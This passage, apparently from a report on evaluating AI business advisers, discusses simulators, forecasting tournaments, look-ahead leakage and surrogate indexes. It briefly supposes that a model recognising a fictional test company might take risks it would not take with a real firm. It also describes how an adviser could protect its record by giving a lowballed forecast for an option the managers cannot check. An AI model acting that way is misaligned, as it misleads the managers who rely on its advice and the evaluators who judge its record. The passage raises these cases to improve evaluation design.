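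Those scores overstate the models' typical performance because each is the best of three runs. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in its other two runs, so its average was about $7 million. Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million only once, so its average was below $10 million. On average, both did worse than the rule. Fable 5's score is hard to interpret because the model refused to continue one run, and Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two.

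In a later version of the results, three models again finished above $1 million (Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol), but none beat the rule. Opus 4.8 had beaten it in June, at least in its best run. The model had not changed, so the reversal must come from changes to the test or scoring, or from luck.

The rule also had an advantage, because the researchers tried different settings for it in the simulator and reported the best, while each model had to learn about the company as it went along. The comparison shows that a simple strategy could have done well, but not that a human manager would have found it.

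Scores also depend on the software around the model. When the researchers ran the same models inside popular coding assistants instead of their own plain set-up, the models acted less often and earned less. An evaluator of the pump maker's AI adviser should therefore test the vendor's whole product, not just the model behind it.

### SMB Bench

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a second simulator, SMB Bench, which tests more closely how models deal with delayed effects. Over a 90-day quarter, a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler that sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. The model starts each morning with no memory except its own notes.

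All three researchers work at Oro AI, which built the benchmark and now uses it to train models. Oro therefore has some interest in current models failing the test. But it has published the records of the runs, so others can check its analysis.

The researchers tested each of 16 models three times on every combination of six businesses and three sets of conditions, which produced 859 valid runs. They compared the models with three programs that use no language model. One follows a fixed buying rule based on the past two weeks of sales, another encodes the practices of experienced wholesalers, and the third is given future events in advance.

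| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model | −$8,667 |

Only the three models in the table beat the fixed rule on average, and none did so in every run. Even the scripted expert earned only 64% of the maximum possible, which was measured using a program with access to future events and so can't be known for a real firm.

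The models' main fault was buying too little. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model had written down its own demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. After broccoli had run out seven days in a row, GPT-6 Astra noted the problem but kept ordering too little, and was out of broccoli on nine of the next ten days.

### Falling orders after missed deliveries

In two of the three sets of conditions, restaurants and caterers that receive less than they ordered cut their later orders. If deliveries to a customer fall 10% short for three weeks, the wholesaler loses two-thirds of that customer's business. The model can prevent this by switching on cover, which makes up any shortfall by buying locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. The wholesaler pays for this immediately, weeks before it sees the benefit.

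Bansal and colleagues examined 323 such quarters, run by nine of the models. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own missed deliveries. In only 12 of those 69 (3.7% of all quarters), it also extended cover to all six customers within three mornings. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters but never acted on it that quickly. On day 33 of one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed the falling orders on outside demand, and it did not switch on cover until day 71.

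The 3.7% measures how often models noticed a mistake and promptly corrected it, not the share of quarters in which they protected their customers. A model that covers everyone from the start never sees orders fall, so it has nothing to diagnose and can't count among the 12. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon covered every customer and GPT-6 Astra covered nearly all. The models' notes may also omit some of what influenced them.

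To check whether the models were responding to lost customers, the researchers also ran a normal version of each business, in which customers don't react to shortfalls. The two versions look identical on the first day. Models made a major change to their cover in 20% of the quarters with reacting customers and 11% of the normal quarters, so about half of the changes in the first group would probably have happened anyway. Claude Fable 5.1 increased its cover more in the normal quarters. Without the normal version, an evaluator could have mistaken this general drift in cover for learning.

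In one run, Gemini 4 Argon covered two customers on day 2 and left four without cover. On day 10 it detected that orders from the four had roughly halved while the other two were ordering as much as before, and it covered the four the same morning. By leaving four customers uncovered, it had in effect created a small control group, though not a randomly chosen one.

### Replaying the decision

SMB Bench can restore any morning of a past run exactly, with the same stock, cash, customers and future random events. An evaluator can then change one decision and rerun the rest of the quarter.

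The researchers used this to test advice that the models had given themselves. They took 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or the related GPT-6.1 Sol had run out of a product for much of a week and written a note to stock more. The models followed their own notes in only eight cases. When the researchers replayed the quarters with the orders described in the notes, profit rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. For a store with quarterly sales of $200,000, that would be $2,600 to $5,400, a large gain compared with Astra's average profit of $7,749.

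In the formula for the value of advice, the original run gives Y(without advice) and the replay gives Y(with advice). The result covers only two models and one kind of decision, in weeks when the shelves had just been empty and advice to buy more was especially likely to be right.

The researchers used the same method to run something close to a trial of an adviser. They restored 24 situations from day 60 of earlier runs and had an open model, Qwen3.8, finish each quarter with and without extra written guidance. The guidance contained formulas for estimating sales lost to empty shelves and tips from wholesalers. It raised profit by $959 on average, with a standard error of $332. With the guidance, Qwen3.8 beat the original run in nine of the 24 cases, compared with two without it. In this test people advised an AI, but an evaluator could just as well have an AI advise people.

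Good advice on one decision can also cause problems in other parts of the business. The researchers trained Qwen3.8 on replayed quarters and then tested it on a business it had not seen. The trained model withdrew its customers' cover about once a quarter, down from six times before training. Profit rose by an estimated $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the true gain could be zero. The model kept so little stock that it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, nearly three times as much as Astra. It was right to protect its customers, but it needed to order stock earlier to make that affordable.

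### A business school exercise

A bad broccoli order does its damage within days or weeks, and the buyer can place a better one the next morning, so buying broccoli is not a strategic choice. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) used a simulation closer to strategy, a popular business school exercise called Back Bay Battery. Over eight periods, the player divides a research budget between an established battery technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new one.

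Allen and McDonald tested 34 models and compared them with the past results of 249 MBA students. Scores improved with each generation until early 2025, when OpenAI's o3-mini came first and several models beat the student average. The larger models that followed, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, did worse than both the earlier models and the students. These larger models earned high profits from the old technology but invested too little in the new one.

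Whether this counts as a decline depends on how the score weights total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology. Suppose one model scores 90, 60 and 20 on these, and another scores 70, 70 and 60. With equal weights, the second wins by 67 to 57. If profit counts for 70% and the others for 15% each, the first wins by 75 to 69. Allen and McDonald have a good reason to include the new technology, since a firm that neglects it may have no future after the eighth period. But the simulation stops there, so the new technology's weight is a substitute for simulating later results. The students played before this score existed, so they can't have been trying to maximise it.

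An earlier experiment at the University of Cambridge had 344 students and bank managers run a simulated car company. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, GPT-4o outperformed them on many measures but performed badly when unexpected events occurred. Much of CEO-Bench's difficulty also came from changing conditions, and the task became much easier when its designers removed the competitor.

### Whose theory of business?

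A simulator rewards only what its designers believe causes success. Clayton Christensen, who helped write Back Bay Battery, was famous for the theory that leading firms fail because they neglect new technologies. The game is designed to teach that lesson, so a model that neglects the new battery does badly, though the same choice might work better in an industry where the new technology fails.

CEO-Bench has similar assumptions. Its competitor copies part of any improvement the company makes, but copies less of those aimed at one group of customers. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 spent almost 90% of their development budget on these targeted improvements, compared with 43% for most of the other models. This may be a good strategy for real software companies, but the models' success in the simulator is no evidence for it, because the designers wrote the rule that made it profitable.

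SMB Bench is based on more data. Its designers fitted walk-in demand to public retail records and consulted wholesalers. But they decided themselves how customers would react to missed deliveries. If real restaurants are more forgiving, expensive cover against missed deliveries would often waste money, and some of the models that lose marks for reacting slowly would be right to do so. The designers also chose the 18 tasks from 42 candidates partly because ignoring the delayed effect was costly in them, so the same habits would probably do less harm in an ordinary quarter.

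In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which a model runs a vending machine business, another AI model plays the supplier. The Decoder reports that CEO-Bench's designers chose fixed rules instead because an AI supplier may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. But fixed rules leave out much of what a strategist deals with. CEO-Bench reduces the product to a single quality score, so a model can't earn anything by thinking of a better product.

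Models may also recognise the exercise. Back Bay Battery is widely taught, so a model's training data may include the lesson that the new technology matters. Allen and McDonald disguised the names to prevent this. The risk will grow for CEO-Bench and SMB Bench, because both teams have published records of their runs and later models may train on them. Disguised names don't hide that the company is fictional. A model that detects this might take risks with the company's money that it would not take with a real firm's, and scoring a test by the best of three runs would reward that behaviour.

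### Running a company and advising one

Most of these tests put the model in charge. It needs no board's approval, and the simulator carries out its orders exactly, so the tests skip two of the four steps from recommendation to result. The Kenyan trial suggests that these steps matter a lot, since owners there received similar advice and used it very differently.

A poor manager could still be a useful adviser. GPT-6 Astra's notes contained good advice about restocking that the model didn't follow in its own purchases, and a human buyer who read them might have earned more. A good manager could also be a poor adviser. A model running CEO-Bench's company can revise its prices every week, so it can do well by correcting its mistakes quickly. The pump maker's adviser doesn't have that chance, because it delivers only one report and the firm can't move the plant after a bad month.

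A better test of advice would keep the manager the same and change only the adviser. An AI model acting as manager could run the same company several times with the same random events, once without advice and once with each adviser. The evaluator could also use human managers, but would need different people for each run, because anyone who has played once knows what is coming. Repeating the test with several managers would show whether an adviser helps only those who were already doing well.

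No one appears to have shown that a high score in any of these simulations predicts better results in a real business. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no live firms. Beating MBA students is weak evidence of real-world value, because it counts only if students who do well in the game go on to run better companies.

A direct test would assign models at random to advise real firms, then compare the models' ranking by simulator score with their ranking by effect on the firms. Even with all 16 models in SMB Bench, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a link only if the true correlation were about 0.65 or higher. That figure assumes the evaluator knows each model's real effect exactly, but even a rough estimate would take a large trial for each model.

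An easier check would be to enter the decisions a real firm made over the past five years and see whether the simulator roughly reproduces the firm's sales and profits. A simulator that failed would be a poor way to judge advice to that firm, though passing would not prove that the simulator is right about the choices the firm rejected.

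## Forecasting tests and what they leave out

A forecasting test compares an AI model's predictions with real results instead of simulated ones. The pump maker's report relies on such predictions, because its case for the plant depends on how much the plant would earn. In the most convincing tests, the model makes its predictions before anyone knows the results, so it can't have learned them in training.

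### A tournament on live projects

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) ran a test of this kind on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products that entrepreneurs hope to make. They chose 30 American technology projects that launched after every model's training cut-off (the date of the most recent text in its training data). Over three days in autumn 2025, while the campaigns were still running, 19 models predicted which projects would raise the most money. The models read a summary of about 500 words for each project, which left out its name and the amount raised so far.

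Ranking 30 projects at once is difficult, so each model compared two at a time and named a winner. It judged every pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever project came first, which made 870 comparisons per model. Each project's number of wins, out of 58 comparisons, determined its rank.

The researchers then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well each predicted ranking matched the real one:

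ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of projects and d is the gap between a project's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Suppose a model ranks four projects A, B, C, D and the true order is B, A, C, D. A and B are each off by one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

For comparison, 346 managers judged three pairs each, and the researchers combined their choices into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or search engines. The last column of the table shows the money raised by each forecaster's top five picks as a share of the money raised by the actual top five.

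| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The best model's lead over the managers is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and with 19 models and only three investors, the models had more chances to score high by luck. But most of OpenAI's GPT-5 models also scored around 0.7, so the result doesn't depend on one model. Averaging the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. On a second set of 26 projects, the correlations were slightly lower, but the strongest models mostly stayed near the top.

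The managers ranked the projects little better than chance, yet their top five included most of the big earners. One project raised about 41% of the true top five's money, so the last column depends heavily on whether a forecaster picked that project. An investor who can back only five projects would care most about this column, but luck also affects it more than the others.

Unlike the expert ratings of business plans described earlier, this test uses a real outcome, the money a project raised in a campaign of a few weeks. But a product can attract plenty of backers and then arrive late, work badly or find no other customers. Language models may also be particularly good at predicting which description will appeal to the public. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out rivals' reactions, long time horizons and the firm's own ability to carry out a plan, all of which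 matter to the pump maker.

### Past cases and look-ahead leakage

A live test of five-year forecasts takes five years, so researchers often test models on past cases instead, a method called backtesting. The main danger is look-ahead leakage, which means testing a model on cases whose results may have been in its training data. For example, a model that correctly predicts the success of a start-up from 2012 may be reproducing its training data rather than forecasting.

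*From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) introduces RouteCast, a method in which fixed code turns a model's judgments into a ranking of strategies. In a small test, Manchuliantsau applied it to companies that had joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator between 2012 and 2014, using descriptions meant to contain only what people knew at the time. Six of the 21 companies with a clear result had succeeded. A language model also judged the companies directly, first with their identities hidden and then with them shown.

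The test's score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model judge scored 0.678 with identities hidden (95% interval 0.419 to 0.897) and 0.761 with them shown (0.515 to 0.944).

Leakage would produce an increase like this, but the intervals overlap almost completely. Six successes and 15 failures make 90 pairs, and the two scores differ by only seven or eight pairs. Moving one successful company past eight failures in the ranking would be enough to account for the difference.

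The paper's list of cases is another hint, as it flags four of the six successes as recognised, compared with two of the 15 failures. A judge that knew nothing about business and ranked the recognised companies above the rest would have an AUC of 0.77, slightly above the model's score with identities shown. RouteCast scored 0.756 and a simple formula 0.700, also with very wide intervals. Manchuliantsau, who is developing a commercial version, presents the test as a check that the method can work and does not claim that it beats a model judge.

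In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of hiding identities on a much larger scale. Their data set describes 9,000 founders, most of them American, as they were before starting their latest company. The 810 founders counted as successes built companies that sold or went public for over $500 million, or that raised over $500 million. The others had raised at most $4 million at the start and got no further within eight years.

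Chen and colleagues removed names, employers and dates from the profiles and replaced each university with its place in a world ranking. They then asked models to identify 300 of the successful founders. They also compared how well two OpenAI models predicted success from the anonymous profiles and from fuller ones that left out only the founder's name.

| | Fuller profiles | Anonymous profiles |
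|---|---|---|
| Founders identified by a model without web search | 17.2% | 1.3% |
| Founders identified by a model with web search | 77.0% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o: share of its picks that succeeded | 45.8% | 29.1% |
| o3: share of its picks that succeeded | 51.7% | 42.4% |
| o3: share of all successes it picked | 20.6% | 7.0% |

Anonymizing the profiles also removes legitimate information, so leakage may explain only part of the drop. Chen and colleagues suspect that leakage explains most of the drop. The anonymous version probably still allows some hindsight, because the profiles give each company's industry and a model trained in the 2020s has information about which industries boomed in the 2010s.

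The paper reports that GPT-4o's picks succeeded 3.2 times as often as the average founder, compared with 2.9 times for leading venture capital firms. But 9% of the founders in the data set succeeded, against 1.9% in reality. If GPT-4o made errors at the same rates in a realistic sample, about 7.4% of its picks would succeed, compared with 5.6% for the leading firms. The investors also had a harder job, because they had to compete for the best founders and they met companies with middling results, which seem to count as neither successes nor failures in the data set.

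Telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably stop it from using its knowledge of them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably judge which parts of their knowledge predate a given day. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites research in which models recalled economic figures even after researchers told them to respect a historical cutoff date.

A model's faint memory of an outcome can distort a forecasting test almost as much as a clear one. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, without any memory of the outcome, a model would give a venture a 40% chance of success, and the venture succeeds. Its score would be (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If a vague memory of the success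 moves the forecast to 70%, halfway to 100%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this result in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* and show that leakage helps a model most when the outcome was surprising. A leaky test therefore exaggerates a model's skill most on surprising outcomes, where a strategist's judgment would be most valuable.

Zhang and Stadie also examined the usual check for leakage, which is whether a model scores better on events before its cut-off than after it. They tested five models only on questions whose answers came after the cut-off, and four still did significantly better on the older questions. The likely reason is that a model's training data is more out of date a year after the cut-off than shortly after it. Testing a second model whose training data can't include any of the answers helps to separate this effect from leakage.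 If its scores decline equally over the same period, outdated training data is enough to explain the pattern. Bijnens and colleagues applied the same difference-in-differences reasoning to Belgian firms.

The wording of a forecasting question can reveal its answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that if a test already has an answer to "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", the answer must be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one data set and 10% in another had this flaw. Search results can also hint at later events. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Business cases have a similar problem, since people tend to write about the foreign plants that did spectacularly well or badly.

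A more thorough solution is to train models only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models, one for each cut-off year from 2013 to 2024. An evaluator could give the 2015 model the accounts of a firm that was considering a foreign plant in 2016, then compare its forecast with the firm's results up to 2021. In a test on stock returns, models trained on text from the outcome period had a significant advantage. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, found only a modest advantage in a similar test, so its size depends on the model and the task.

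These date-limited models are tiny by current standards, which limits what they can show about a commercial adviser. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its chat models as a conservative lower bound. Date limits can also fail. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model with a 1930 cut-off that still had information about the president in 1936.

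### From weeks to decades

Live tests avoid these problems, and on short-range questions AI now does about as well as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by a negligible 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

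The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Wilson's comparison avoids this problem because the professionals and the AI systems competed in the same season.

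Results on ForecastBench's main leaderboard appear 50 days after a system submits its forecasts, but the pump maker needs forecasts for five years. There is little direct evidence on whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy, so an adviser's short-range record may not be a useful guide.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, with questions ranging from the next few years to 2100. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasters' accuracy on these had almost no correlation with their views on the risks by 2100, so the short-range results can't settle the disagreement about those risks. Short-range skill could still be useful over long periods, since nobody knows yet who is right about 2100.

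The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The pump maker's adviser should have to beat the same rules. If foreign demand for pumps has grown 4% a year for a decade, the pump maker can forecast 4% growth without an adviser.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts old enough to check. In 1988 and 1997, a total of 47 participants estimated the chances that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within five, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers scored the forecasts in 2022 and split the average Brier score into two parts.

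One part measures calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. An adviser is well calibrated if, for example, the ventures it gives a 70% chance of success succeed about 70% of the time. But if 30% of ventures in an industry succeed, an adviser that gives every venture a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and no help in choosing between them. The other part, refinement, measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and a lower score is better on both parts.

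| | Average Brier score | Calibration | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.054 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.094 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.090 |

All four groups were well calibrated, so calibration alone would not have shown who knew more. The nuclear specialists' error was less than half what it would have been if they had always stated the average rate of change, while the other three groups' error was about a quarter lower. Accuracy also declined with time much faster for borders, where specialists had no advantage, than for nuclear weapons. An adviser's advantage may therefore last longer in some subjects than in others, so an evaluator should test it separately for subjects such as demand, costs and exchange rates.

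Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few people. They deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, such as borders, and markets for industrial goods can change much faster. But the pump maker's five-year period matches the shortest one in the study, and participants spent only about a minute on each country.

A long-range forecast also has to be precise enough to check. According to Open Philanthropy, many old forecasts are too vague to score, and the data needed to score others are missing or private. A forecast of €12 million in sales in the third year can be proved wrong, unlike a forecast of "strong growth abroad".

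### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters before the results arrive. Each forecaster predicts what a separate group of capable forecasters will answer, and earns more the closer that prediction is to the group's median. If the groups can't communicate and everyone expects the others to work carefully, the best strategy is usually to estimate the true probability, because the others will probably end up near it too. A vendor could use this to pay forecasters within a week for careful work on the pump maker's five-year prospects.

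Reciprocal scoring fails when the group used as the benchmark is wrong. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Scored against the experts' 8.6%, a forecaster who had said 60% would have had a squared error of 0.26, compared with 0.004 for one who said 2.3%. Scored against the real result, the errors are 0.16 for the 60% forecast and 0.95 for the 2.3% forecast, so reciprocal scoring would have rewarded the worse forecast.

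It also discourages forecasters from using information that others lack. A forecaster who knows that the pump maker's key engineer refuses to move abroad may put the plant's chances at 40%, but would earn more by answering 60% if the others don't know about the engineer.

Related AI forecasters tend to agree with each other whether or not they are right. In the Kickstarter tournament, the rankings by most of the GPT-5 models correlated with each other at 0.80 to 0.97, higher than any model's correlation with the money raised. An evaluator who used one of these models to score another would overestimate the second model's accuracy.

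### Forecasts for the option not taken

Manchuliantsau distinguishes between ranking cases correctly, stating well-calibrated probabilities, and improving decisions. The tests above measure the first two. To give advice, an AI also has to forecast what would happen under each option. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts such conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

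The pump maker's adviser forecasts an average profit of €22.7 million from building the plant and €20 million from staying in the domestic market, but the managers can check only the forecast for the option they choose. An adviser could exploit this to protect its record by forecasting a profit of only €5 million from the plant. That would steer the firm towards the domestic market, which the adviser predicts well, and the managers could never check the €5 million forecast.

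Collecting forecasts from many firms doesn't solve the problem if the firms choose for themselves. Suppose half of all pump makers are strong and half are weak, and building abroad would reduce each one's profit by €2 million.

| | Profit at home | Profit with a foreign plant |
|---|---|---|
| Strong firms | €30 million | €28 million |
| Weak firms | €14 million | €12 million |

If only the strong firms build, an adviser that can't tell the two types apart will learn that firms with foreign plants earn €28 million and firms without them earn €14 million. Both forecasts are right for the firms that make each choice. But if the adviser used them to recommend a plant, every firm that followed the advice would lose €2 million. The error again comes from selection, which even a perfect forecasting record does not prevent.

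The solution is to let chance make some of the choices. If a lottery decided which pump makers built, the builders would average €20 million and the others €22 million, and the adviser's error would be obvious. The lottery doesn't have to decide every case evenly. Suppose each firm follows the recommendation with a probability of 95% and takes the other option with a probability of 5%. The evaluator scores the forecast for whichever option the firm takes and divides that score by the option's probability:

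weighted score = score / P(option)

The forecast for the option a firm doesn't take gets a score of zero. Averaged over many firms, the weighting cancels out, because P × score / P = score. Each forecast therefore counts as much as it would if the evaluator could always see the result, so the adviser gains nothing by being careless or dishonest about the option it advises against.

The lottery makes the results noisy and deliberately gives some firms what is probably the worse option. With a 5% lottery, an evaluator needs about 2,000 firms to see 100 results for options that the adviser rejected, and each of those results has to be counted 20 times. If the adviser is right that the plant would earn €2.7 million more than staying at home, the lottery costs each firm an average of 0.05 × €2.7 million = €135,000, nearly three times the price of the report. Few boards would agree to that. They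 might accept a lottery when the options look about equally good, or for smaller choices such as which of two regions to enter first, but an adviser that does well on those choices may not do well on bigger ones.

A large advantage of random choices is that evaluators can reuse the results. Suppose 1,000 firms each toss a coin to choose between two options and record their results five years later. An evaluator can show a new AI adviser each firm's original accounts and ask what it would have recommended. The coin will have matched the adviser's recommendation in about half the cases, purely by chance, so the average result of those firms estimates what all the firms would have earned by following its advice. Evaluators could use the same 1,000 results to test every new model, as long as the results stay out of the training data.

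## Early indicators and long-run trials of AI advisers

An experiment with real firms can take five years to produce results, so evaluators look for a surrogate, an early measure used in place of a later outcome. Cancer researchers use one when they judge a treatment by whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. The pump maker's board might judge its foreign plant by the orders the plant wins in its first year.

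In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when an early measure can stand in for a late outcome. Once an evaluator knows a firm's early measure, knowing whether the firm had the advice must not help to predict the late outcome. So the advice must affect the late outcome only through the early measure. Suppose two similar firms each win €2 million of foreign orders in the first year, one with the adviser and one without. If Prentice's condition holds, their expected five-year profits are the same. The condition fails if the advised firm won its orders by offering a generous guarantee, because first-year orders don't reflect the repair bills that will arrive in year four.

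### The surrogate index

A single early measure will rarely meet this condition. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into a surrogate index, a prediction of the late outcome fitted on older data. The method needs two datasets. One comes from a trial and records which firms got the advice and how each did early on. The other is the older data, which must record early measures and late outcomes but doesn't have to include any firms that got the advice.

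The evaluator first uses the older data to estimate the average late outcome Y for firms with given early measures S and background characteristics X, such as size and industry:

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This function is the index. The evaluator then puts each trial firm's early measures into it, which gives a predicted late outcome for every firm, and compares the two groups:

estimated effect = average h(S, X) with the advice − average h(S, X) without it

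If h is linear, the estimated effect is the sum of the advice's effects on the early measures, each multiplied by that measure's weight in the older data. Suppose that in the older data each extra €1 million of first-year orders goes with €3 million more profit over five years, and each extra percentage point of customer retention with €0.1 million more. If the advice raises first-year orders by €0.5 million and retention by four points, the estimated effect on five-year profit is 3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = €1.9 million.

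The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The groups with and without the advice must be similar, which a lottery ensures. The early measures together must satisfy Prentice's condition. The link between early measures and late outcomes must be the same in the trial as in the older data, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. If each €1 million of orders now brings only €2 million of profit because foreign customers bargain harder, the estimate above should be €1.4 million. An evaluator with only the two data sets can't test the second or third assumption, because neither contains both the advice and the late outcome.

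### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a programme whose long-run results they already had. In the late 1980s, California randomly assigned welfare recipients to a job assistance programme called GAIN or to a control group, and researchers tracked their employment for nine years. In Riverside County, which had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, GAIN raised the average quarterly employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

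Athey and colleagues tried to reproduce the 6.4 using only the early results from Riverside. Their older data covered 13,725 people in three other Californian counties and did not record who had been in the programme. The early measures were employment, earnings and welfare payments. The table compares the index with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the average effect so far will continue.

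| Quarters of early results | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After a year and a half, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the simple average was almost twice as high. The programme's effect faded, and the index allowed for this because early jobs in the other counties had often not lasted either. Its standard error was 0.6 points, half that of the direct estimate, because a prediction leaves out much of the random variation in people's later careers.

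Only the nine-year results show that six quarters were enough. An evaluator who stopped after one quarter would have estimated a gain of 1.1 points, with a small standard error and no sign of a problem.

The comparability assumption also failed a direct test. Among people with the same background and the same first six quarters, later employment differed between Riverside and the other counties. The gap was only about one percentage point, so it had little effect here. Without the assumption, the data are compatible with any effect from −7.6 to 19.4 points. Without Prentice's condition, the range is −18.6 to 12.4. Most of the index's apparent precision therefore comes from these assumptions.

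### Two months at Netflix and 20 years in Kenya

In the largest check, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 randomised experiments on the algorithms that choose what to show each Netflix member. For each of the 1,098 changes tested, they compared an index built from the first 14 days with the effect measured over 63 days. They report that the two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. The index never recommended a change that turned out to be significantly harmful.

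The 95% is less impressive because a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, the share of changes with no significant effect over 63 days. The 95% also conflicts with other figures in the paper. The index showed significant effects for about 13.5% of changes and the 63-day measurement for about 21%, so they must have disagreed on at least 7.5%, more than the 5% that the 95% figure implies. More usefully, a company following the index would have launched 65% of the changes that the 63-day results supported, and those results would have supported 79% of its launches. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing some good changes is acceptable because shorter experiments let a company try many more. That argument doesn't apply to the pump maker, which can't try many foreign plants.

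The long-run outcome in the Netflix study was an average over 63 days, including the 14 days (22%) used to predict it. A five-year result for the pump maker would be much harder to predict from its first few weeks.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the index over periods closer to those of strategic decisions. They used nine randomised trials in developing countries, which measured results 5 to 20 years after programmes such as cash grants in Sri Lanka and Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. On average the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, so a true effect of 0.20 would appear as about 0.15. The researchers suspect that the early surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped, and that the prediction models were also biased.

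Indexes that predicted the late outcome more accurately in the older data were no less biased. So even if a vendor shows that its index predicts five-year profits very well among ordinary firms, estimates of the advice's effect based on that index might still be wrong. Bernard and colleagues found some evidence that the bias was smaller for simpler programmes, which is not encouraging for strategic advice. They could not tell whether the bias grows with the length of the forecast.

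### When the early measure points the wrong way

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That would be dangerous for advice that brings quick gains but losses that emerge slowly.

Suppose that among manufacturers in the past, each extra percentage point of profit margin in the first year predicted 0.8 points of extra margin in the fifth. An AI adviser recommends cutting costs, and the firms that get its advice gain 5 points in the first year. The index predicts a fifth-year gain of

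0.8 × 5 = 4 points

But the firms cut costs by dismissing design engineers. By year five they have no new models to sell, which directly removes 6 points of margin. The true effect is

0.8 × 5 − 6 = −2 points

A larger trial would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. The evaluator needs another early measure. Suppose that among past firms with equal first-year margins, each 1% of design engineers lost was associated with a year-five margin 0.3 points lower. If the advice led firms to lose 20% of their engineers, an index combining both measures correctly predicts a change of 0.8 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2 points. To build that index, the evaluator had to think of the engineers in advance and find older data that included them.

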